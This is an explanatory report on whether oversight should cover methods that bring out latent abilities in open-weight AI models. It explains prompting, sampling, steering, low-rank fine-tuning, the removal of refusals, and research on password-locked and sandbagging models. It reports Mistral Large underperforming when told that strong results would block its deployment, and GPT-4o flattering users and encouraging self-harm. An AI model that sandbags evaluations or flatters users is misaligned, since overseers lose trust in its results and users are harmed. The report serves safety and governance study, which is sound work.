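# Governing the release of methods that bring out latent abilities in AI models

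## Open weights, latent abilities and the question of what to oversee

A large language model computes its text from an input and a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, the developer has the model predict text, compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over trillions of words and word fragments. The final weights determine what the model can do. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, to adapt it to work such as legal drafting, or to make it decline requests for help with weapons. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and can train it to stop declining those requests.

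Most people use AI models through a company's servers, and the company keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sorts access into seven levels. These range from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code developers release without restriction. Most of what people call "open source" AI falls short of that last level because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the data and the training code.

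### What a developer gives up on release

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but it had no way to reach the copies already on other people's machines.

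Hosting sites can still take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier to casual misusers. Takedowns do little to stop a motivated person, who needs only one surviving copy. Surviving copies also make repairs harder. A company can fix a hosted model for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

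Releasing a model's weights also prevents the developer from monitoring people who run their own copies. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can also run filters that screen questions and answers, but these are programs separate from the model, and a person running a private copy does not have to run them.

The distinction between open and hosted models is not sharp, because some hosted models can be fine-tuned too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, by fine-tuning it through a service that OpenAI sold to customers. The paper concludes that restricting open weights leaves the deeper vulnerability untouched. That seems right, but restrictions still seem useful because a host can switch off a harmful fine-tuned version if it discovers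 one.

Open release can still be the right choice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, lists benefits of openness: outsiders can check a developer's claims, hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Some safety research needs the weights because it studies what happens inside the model. The same access lets researchers develop many of the methods that bring out latent abilities.

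### Three situations that "latent" blurs

A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights support but that does not show in ordinary use. People use the term for cases that differ a good deal in what an outsider would have to do to bring out the ability.

In the simplest case, the model can do the task but refuses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a mild example. In its tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks that it was already able to do, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past these trained refusals.

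A model may also have abilities that nobody has yet found out how to elicit. These are hard to study, because any ability a researcher knows about has already been found. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore hid abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the performance without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, including some locked with a different password. The experiments show that a hidden ability can be recovered with only a few demonstrations, but not how often this would work for abilities that nobody hid on purpose. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that training left scattered through the weights. Greenblatt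 and Roger also expect the approach to be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, as when the hidden ability exceeds what human experts can do.

The weights may also not support the task at all, in which case someone would have to teach it to the model and, strictly speaking, no ability is latent. Developers try to bring this about through data filtering, removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk in some experiments, but that one team found its version ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

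An ability nobody has found looks the same from outside as one that does not exist. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Two models can score equally badly on a task and both improve with fine-tuning, although one is surfacing an ability it already had and the other is learning from scratch. The paper proposes telling the two cases apart by how much information the training must supply.

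Before each training example, the model assigns some probability to the correct answer. The lower the probability, the more bits it takes to write that answer down in a code built on the model's predictions. The excess description length adds up how much worse the model did on each example, at the moment it first met it, than the finished model does on average on fresh ones:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

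Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss, in bits, on the correct answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, computed with the weights from just before the model trained on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions.

Suppose two models both begin at 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5. The first takes 3 bits for the first example, 1.5 for the second and 0.5 from then on, so its total excess over the final level is 2.5 + 1, or 3.5 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, with an average excess of 1.25 bits, for a total of about 1,250. Their starting and final scores are identical, but the first model's pattern suggests that the examples brought out an ability it already had, while the second's suggests that they taught it a new one.

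Donoway and colleagues conclude that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas teaching a model a new ability faces a higher and more predictable barrier. But their paper consists of definitions, proofs and toy models, so nobody can yet use it to work out how far a particular released model is from a particular dangerous ability.

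### A review that ends at release

An elicitation method is any technique that makes a model show an ability it already has. It may work by prompting, sampling (drawing many answers and keeping a good one), further training, or steering. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from question to answer. Tampering is altering a model's weights or activations in a way that weakens its safeguards.

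Methods for testing a model's dangerous abilities overlap heavily with methods for exploiting them. A safety tester who fine-tunes a model to find out the worst it can do may carry out the same steps as a criminal who wants to misuse those abilities. Research on these methods is therefore dual-use, meaning that the work is legitimate but other people could use its results to cause serious harm.

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. In September a university group publishes a new elicitation method, which shows that the same model, with its weights unchanged, can give substantial help with something dangerous. The March review missed this ability, perhaps through no fault of the reviewers, and the published weights can no longer be recalled. The remaining points of control are the method itself, the people who share it (its authors,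 the journals, and the sites that host code and altered models) and defences outside the model, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Existing oversight of AI concentrates on models, and the question is whether it should also cover methods. One way to do so would be publication review, an assessment before release of whether and in what form a finding should become public.

Reviewers of an open-weight model can leave a margin for what people will work out after its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include malicious fine-tuning, because someone can tamper with the model once it is released. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set the ability levels that trigger concern more conservatively for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

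Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how much later methods add to what testers could already elicit, which is probably the central question in the dispute. AISI says its hacking tests probably understate the abilities of open-weight models slightly, because it did not pursue special elicitation. If a slight understatement is typical, a sensible margin at release covers most of the problem and the case for overseeing methods is weak. But if a new method can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, any margin wide enough to be safe would also block the release of useful models.

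The case for extending oversight therefore depends on released weights containing dangerous abilities that cost little to bring out. If bringing them out costs as much as building a capable model from scratch, a published method mainly helps those who could have managed without it.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

One way to judge what released weights might contain is to measure how far open models lag behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's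 level 93 days before 3 December. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other measurements from 2026 use different tests. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with earlier proprietary models.

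| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, summer | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, summer | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
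| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model | General | 177 days |

The lag is three to seven months, depending on the ability and the model. These figures all compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may hold stronger ones privately, which would make the true lag longer. During the lag, defenders can use the strongest hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

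For hacking, that period has already ended once. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported similarly strong abilities in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, this time in an open-weight model from Z.AI, released without meaningful safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but Epoch AI's own tests also suggest strong abilities. In those tests, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

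This establishes the premise about dangerous abilities in the case of hacking, but it lends little support to the argument about methods. GLM-5.3's abilities are easy to see, so hardly anyone needs a clever technique to find them. The argument is stronger for models that look harmless but aren't, though the evidence for those cases is more limited.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models have since overtaken those 2025 models on general scores. They may not carry the same biological risk, because a model can do well overall and still lack knowledge that its developer filtered out. AISI also warns against assuming that its hacking results apply to other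 abilities.

Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. But the alteration itself can be small. Bengio and colleagues cite work that undid one type of safeguard with fewer than 100 training examples. Only one person has to make the alteration, since an altered copy spreads as easily as the original. People who download that copy still need hardware to run it, but this barrier falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier in a year or less.

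## How elicitation and steering methods work

The methods a person can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can reword a question or ask it many times. Steering requires control of the machine that runs the model. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use and combine all of these methods. Much of the research uses school arithmetic, where a program can check every answer.

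### Prompting and worked examples

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A different prompt therefore changes the whole computation that follows, but not the model's weights.

Asking a model to work step by step can greatly improve its score. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Qwen1.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 16.0% right when asked for only the final answer and 77.3% when asked to work step by step. In a problem with three purchases and some change, for example, working step by step lets the model write down each subtotal and use it afterwards, instead of producing the final figure in one go.

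Worked examples in a prompt show the model what kind of answer the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?". One solved sum teaches the model almost nothing about addition, but it settles which kind of reply to give, which is why a single example can sometimes improve results so much. Testers can also prefill the answer, which means writing its opening words and letting the model continue.

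Prompting fails when the weights don't support the task. With the step-by-step prompt, Google's gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters (weights) went from 3.0% to 66.6% on GSM8K, while the version with 2 billion went from 5.8% to only 13.3%. The smaller model scored higher without that prompt, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have worried about the wrong model.

### Repeated sampling with a checker

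Models normally pick each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same question can produce different answers. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a success rate of 0.5%, a hundred tries give a 39% chance of at least one right answer, and a thousand tries give 99.3%.

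If a model answers a question correctly 0.5% of the time, a thousand samples will contain about five right answers and 995 wrong ones. A person who can't tell them apart and picks one at random will still be right only 0.5% of the time, the same as if they had asked once. Some answers are easy to check. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them back together. But checking the sum of a very long column of figures takes about as much work as finding it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats sampling and information about answer quality as separate resources. Sampling makes a good answer likely to appear, but it doesn't supply the information needed to pick that answer out.

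Even a fairly good checker can severely limit accuracy. If a checker accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, it would accept five right answers and about ten wrong ones from the thousand tries above, so a random pick from the accepted answers would be right a third of the time. Drawing more answers doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this ceiling in general and shows how far real selection falls short. On a harder set of mathematics problems, samples from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a right answer 98% of the time, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Using other AI models as judges is also limited because their mistakes overlap. In one test, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

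The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of these problems on an average try, so the formula predicts that it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Iyengar calculated 61% from each problem's actual success rate, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Likewise, a model with a 0.5% average might always solve one problem in 200 and never solve the rest, so a thousand tries at one of the others would all fail.

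### Steering

At each layer, or stage, of its computation a model holds a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. Steering adds another list to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the direction to push it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and $h'$ is the list the model uses from then on.

To find $v$, a researcher can run the model on the same arithmetic problems twice, once asking for steps and once asking for only the answer. The researcher then averages the activations from each run and subtracts the second average from the first. The subtraction largely cancels what the two runs share, such as the content of the problems, and leaves roughly the effect of asking for steps.

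Suppose a layer held only two numbers. The average with steps is (3, 1) and the average without is (1, 2), so $v$ is (2, −1). A new problem that doesn't mention steps produces $h$ = (0.5, 2.5). With $\alpha$ = 1, the altered list is (2.5, 1.5), close to the average for step-by-step work, and the model becomes more likely to write out its steps. With $\alpha$ = 5, the list becomes (10.5, −2.5), far from either average, and the output may well be nonsense. Balasubramanian and colleagues limit this problem by rescaling the altered list so that its vector length matches that of $h$.

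The effect disappears as soon as the researcher stops adding $v$. Steering can fail because $v$ is added at the wrong layer, points in the wrong direction or is the wrong size. It also requires a contrast between cases where the model shows the ability and cases where it doesn't, so if nobody can get the model to show the ability even occasionally, researchers have no examples of it to average.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

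Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This removes the need for example answers, but training has nothing to reinforce unless some of the model's attempts succeed.

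Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + AB$$

$W$ is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. $A$ can be a single column of 4,000 numbers and $B$ a single row of 4,000, and multiplying them gives a correction to every number in $W$. The trainer then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million and can share the result as a small file.

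The correction can be far smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with over seven billion, which raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations contain many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, too many for such a small correction to store, whereas a reward contains little irrelevant information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern: training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between an untrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

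Twenty-six bytes are too few to encode the ability to do arithmetic, so nearly all of that ability must already have been in the weights. But the 15-point gain probably overstates what the training brought out. Another comparison in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, puts the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, leaving a gain of under four points. The evidence is stronger on harder problems, where the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Finding a small correction can still take a lot of computation. Training on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 generated answers.

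A higher score after fine-tuning also leaves open whether the training brought out an ability or taught a new one.

### Abilities that someone has hidden

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms in a test. Its developer may have trained it to do so, or the behaviour may have emerged unintentionally. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with known hidden abilities to compare methods for overcoming sandbagging. Some were password-locked, like those Greenblatt and Roger made. Others had an additional defence called circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activations when the password is missing.

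Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can use it.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over steering because the model's error on each correct answer indicates how to change the weights, so the tester doesn't need to know where the lock is. Someone who steers has to choose the right layer, direction and strength beforehand. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) offer a more specific reason in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They measured where a locked model's activations lay along the direction separating its locked and unlocked states. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked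 state at +68. Accuracy barely changed until the activations had been moved about 60% of the way, then jumped, so steering that stops short of this threshold looks like a complete failure.

Le and colleagues therefore set the position to its unlocked value instead of adding a fixed amount. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It also worked on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and partly on a third.

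That explains the earlier failure quite well, but steering is still not a full replacement for fine-tuning. A tester can copy the unlocked value only after seeing the model unlocked. As few as two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples were enough, but Le and colleagues used the password to obtain them. Without it, recovery fell to about 28%. Circuit-breaking also largely resisted steering. Judged only by which letter the released circuit-broken model favoured, steering seemed to recover 89% of the ability, but most of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and the coherent recovery was only 35%.

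Fine-tuning has had mixed results too. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models. They told one model to underperform, and it scored 24% on a general-knowledge test. They took two others from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly after each method.

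| Method | Told to underperform | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 16 | 58 | 27 |
| Prefilling | 31 | 57 | 61 |
| Random noise in the weights | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| Low-rank adapter | 65 | 39 | 55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68 | 28 | 58 |

Fine-tuning was by far the best method for the model that had only received an instruction. On the password-locked model, it did worse than a few worked examples, and its results varied widely between runs. Le and colleagues did not have these problems when fine-tuning locked models they had built themselves, so the details of the lock and the training seem to matter a good deal. Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results by first finding the components whose links with related components weakened most during sandbagging, then training small corrections to only those components. This method reached 52% on the password-locked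 model.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

The noise test in that table needs no demonstrations or password. Adding small random numbers to a model's weights should normally make it worse. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that in a sandbagging model the noise might disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the ability, which would raise the score.

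They found this in all 17 combinations of model and test in which they had told the model to do badly. In their most interesting case, they gave no such instruction, but Mistral Large came across a note while doing arithmetic problems saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% on 30 problems, and two noisy versions got 100%. Choosing the best of many noisy versions inflates any model's score, but the procedure raised the score by 51.5% in this case and by only 7.5% when the note said instead that poor performance would be penalised.

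In later tests by Le and colleagues, noise recovered only 0% to 3% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, although Tice and colleagues had seen clear gains on two locked models of their own. A jump in the score is therefore good evidence that a model has hidden abilities, but evaluators can conclude little if there is no jump. The test takes few enough resources to be worth running anyway, and Tice and colleagues have added it to AISI's software for outside evaluators.

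### Moving an ability from one model to another

Simply adding a steering vector works much better when nobody has hidden the ability. In April 2026, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the vector from a different model in a method they call Unlock.

Balasubramanian and colleagues begin with two versions of a source model, one that shows the ability and one that doesn't, and average the difference between the two versions' activations to get a vector. The versions can be the same model with different prompts, or a model before and after fine-tuning. The vector has no meaning in another model, whose activations may even have a different length, so the researchers run the same problems through the source and target models and fit a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They then pass the vector through this map and add the result to the target's activations as the target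 runs. They don't need answers to the problems, and they don't train the target.

For step-by-step reasoning they used five families of open-weight models. These are some of the results on GSM8K, where "before" means asking the target for a bare answer:

| Source | Target | Before | With transferred vector | With a step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
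| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| gemma-2-2B | gemma-2-9B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

In each of these cases, simply asking for steps worked better than the vector, so for this ability the transfer is more scientifically interesting than practically useful. The last row is the most relevant to latent abilities. A vector from the larger Gemma model barely helped the smaller one, which gained little from a step-by-step prompt either.

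A second experiment is more impressive because every model already had a step-by-step prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between Qwen3-4B before and after its developer's later training and added it to a version of the larger Qwen3-14B that had not had that training. The larger model's score on AGIEval Math, a mathematics test, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The 14B model that had gone through the full later training scored 67.8%. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because 67.8% was unusually low for a larger model, given that the trained 4B model scored 75.6%. Transferring the difference from the 14B model to the 4B model raised the score in one version of the experiment and lowered it in another.

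These results are consistent with *The Elicitation Game*, because nobody had trained the Qwen and gemma models to conceal their arithmetic. They do suggest that a small, cheap model can sometimes be used to bring out an ability in a larger one. So far the evidence covers mathematical reasoning, mostly between models of the same family, and we don't yet know whether the approach extends to specialised factual knowledge.

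### Elicitation or creation

If oversight were to cover elicitation methods, regulators would need a way to decide what counts as one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a criterion based on a model's "accessible support", the behaviour it can produce within a realistic budget of tries, search and training. Under their criterion, training is elicitation if it makes behaviour already within that support more likely, and creation if it extends the support.

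Their argument rests on a formula for reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ from $p_0(y)$ to

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the answer and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it began. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. If the model was right 0.5% of the time before, it is now right 99% of the time. If it was right once in a trillion tries, it is now right about once in 45 million. The same training makes a rare ability reliable and leaves a practically absent one practically absent.

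Some tasks fall between these cases because they require a long chain of individually unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling almost never completes the chain, but a search that keeps promising partial solutions might, and so might feedback on each step. Li and Liu count this as extending the model's reach. They also argue that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model something new through demonstrations from a stronger model, and that reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there. They therefore reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning only elicits abilities while reinforcement learning discovers them.

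A regulator would struggle to apply this line. A method might raise a model's success rate at some kind of sum from 0.5% to 90%. If the regulator allows ten tries, the original model has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, and the method looks like creation. If the regulator allows a thousand, the chance is 99.3%, and the same method looks like elicitation. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation method and the budget.

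A rule could fix the number of tries a model gets at each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries before and after training. If that chance rises, training has expanded what the model can solve. It can also fall while first-try accuracy improves, which means the model has become more reliable on some problems and lost the ability to solve others. This test works for arithmetic because a program can mark hundreds of answers per problem. It would be much harder to use for abilities that only a specialist or a laboratory experiment can assess, including many that a regulator would care about.

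A method's classification would also depend on the model. Step-by-step prompting brings out a good deal of arithmetic ability in gemma-2-9B but little in gemma-2-2B. A regulator could classify a method for a particular model, but readers of a paper can try its method on any model, including ones that don't exist yet.

*Bits That Count* applies the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues to real models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough. The pattern held for arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, among other tasks, and controlled experiments linked it to what the model had learned earlier. The measure replaces a budget of tries with a quantity that one can compute from a training run. But Donoway and colleagues show that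 this quantity depends on the training procedure and that learning a format can distort it. A model that only learns to write "The answer is 12" may appear to have quickly gained an ability. A regulator using it would have to prescribe the training procedure and score only the answers.

The distinction between eliciting and teaching an ability therefore seems useful to a tester who wants to know how easily others could reach that ability, but it seems a poor boundary for a legal rule. A rule limited to elicitation would also miss cheap published methods for teaching a dangerous ability, which could do as much harm. A rule based on a method's cost and how much it improves performance on specified models would not require deciding where the ability came from.

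### Why safety testers need the same methods

A developer who says that a model cannot do something dangerous is making a claim about the best result anyone could get from it, and testing with one plain prompt is not enough to support that claim. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit a model's abilities. In the first, developers prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse, and often give it tools or a program that organises its work. In the second, they fine-tune the model on the particular dangerous task. The first is convenient because developers can use one version for many tests, whereas the second requires separate training for each ability.

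Testers need more than one method, although a single working method is enough for someone who wants to misuse a model. In the results for Mistral's models, a tester who relied on worked examples would have badly underestimated the model instructed to underperform, and one who relied on fine-tuning could have underestimated the password-locked model.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their steering method could bring out restricted abilities. They argue that it adds little risk because it requires access to a model's activations, which confines misuse to open-weight models, and fine-tuning already works about as well on those. They released their code. Their argument is reasonable about which abilities someone could bring out, but weaker about the resources needed, because one of the advantages they claim for the method is that it needs no training or labelled answers. How much that saving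 would help someone depends on the resources already needed to alter an open-weight model.

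## What tests show about released models and the cost of altering them

An open-weight model gives dangerous help only if it answers the request and the answer works. Researchers who alter models mostly measure whether the model answers or refuses, because a program can grade that, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about the model's ability. The difference matters because removing a model's refusals costs far less than giving it an ability it lacks.

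Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Many people don't have to spend even that, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report.

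### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of alteration

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested willingness far more broadly. They took 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and altered each in nine ways. Two methods fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary business might. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples in various forms, and one changes the activations but not the weights. Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

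Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and method, or 7,560 trials in all, and kept the most harmful result for each pairing. They excluded any trial in which the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 50% had to stay at 45% or above. Without this limit, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but is of little use. When they searched for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, which is not far above guessing.

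Even with the limit, at least one method worked on each of the 21 models. Their worst-case harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, all passed 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though less, so a company can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

Larger models don't seem to resist harmful fine-tuning any better. In a smaller set of trials, one kind of harmful fine-tuning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a Llama model with 70 billion to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a smaller version. Hossain and colleagues call these tests of larger models preliminary.

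### What the harmfulness score measures

An automated grader scores each of the model's answers to harmful requests on how fully it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that 74% of the answers would work. Nobody carried out the instructions, and a confident, detailed answer can score well even if it contains a mistake that would make it fail.

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the test, passed 0.74 like the others, but a model of that size holds little specialist knowledge and probably couldn't help much with anything difficult. The score also mixes willingness to answer with quality of writing. Llama models given their developer's later training usually ended up with higher scores than the versions without it. Hossain and colleagues looked at the components of the score and found that both versions refused about equally often, but the further-trained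 models wrote better answers.

The 10% limit rules out models that the alteration has badly damaged, but it relies on a test of general knowledge. A model can keep its general knowledge and still be very poor at the dangerous task because it was already poor at it before the alteration.

Uplift, the quantity that matters for safety, is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a different model. Researchers can measure it directly with a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Such trials are slow and expensive, and for the most dangerous tasks researchers can run them only on harmless substitutes. A model can't provide uplift if it refuses to help, so a high harmfulness score does show that refusals won't protect anyone, but it is weak evidence of how much uplift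 the model provides.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure ability directly before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

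They first removed the model's refusals with a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to do well at biology, and another to solve hacking puzzles from security competitions. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to fall below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

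The biology results separate willingness to answer from ability. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts. The other in-house biology tests drew few refusals, and their results were more mixed. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though part of the training had targeted that weakness. It scored one point above o3 on one in-house test and below it on the rest. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use the browser.

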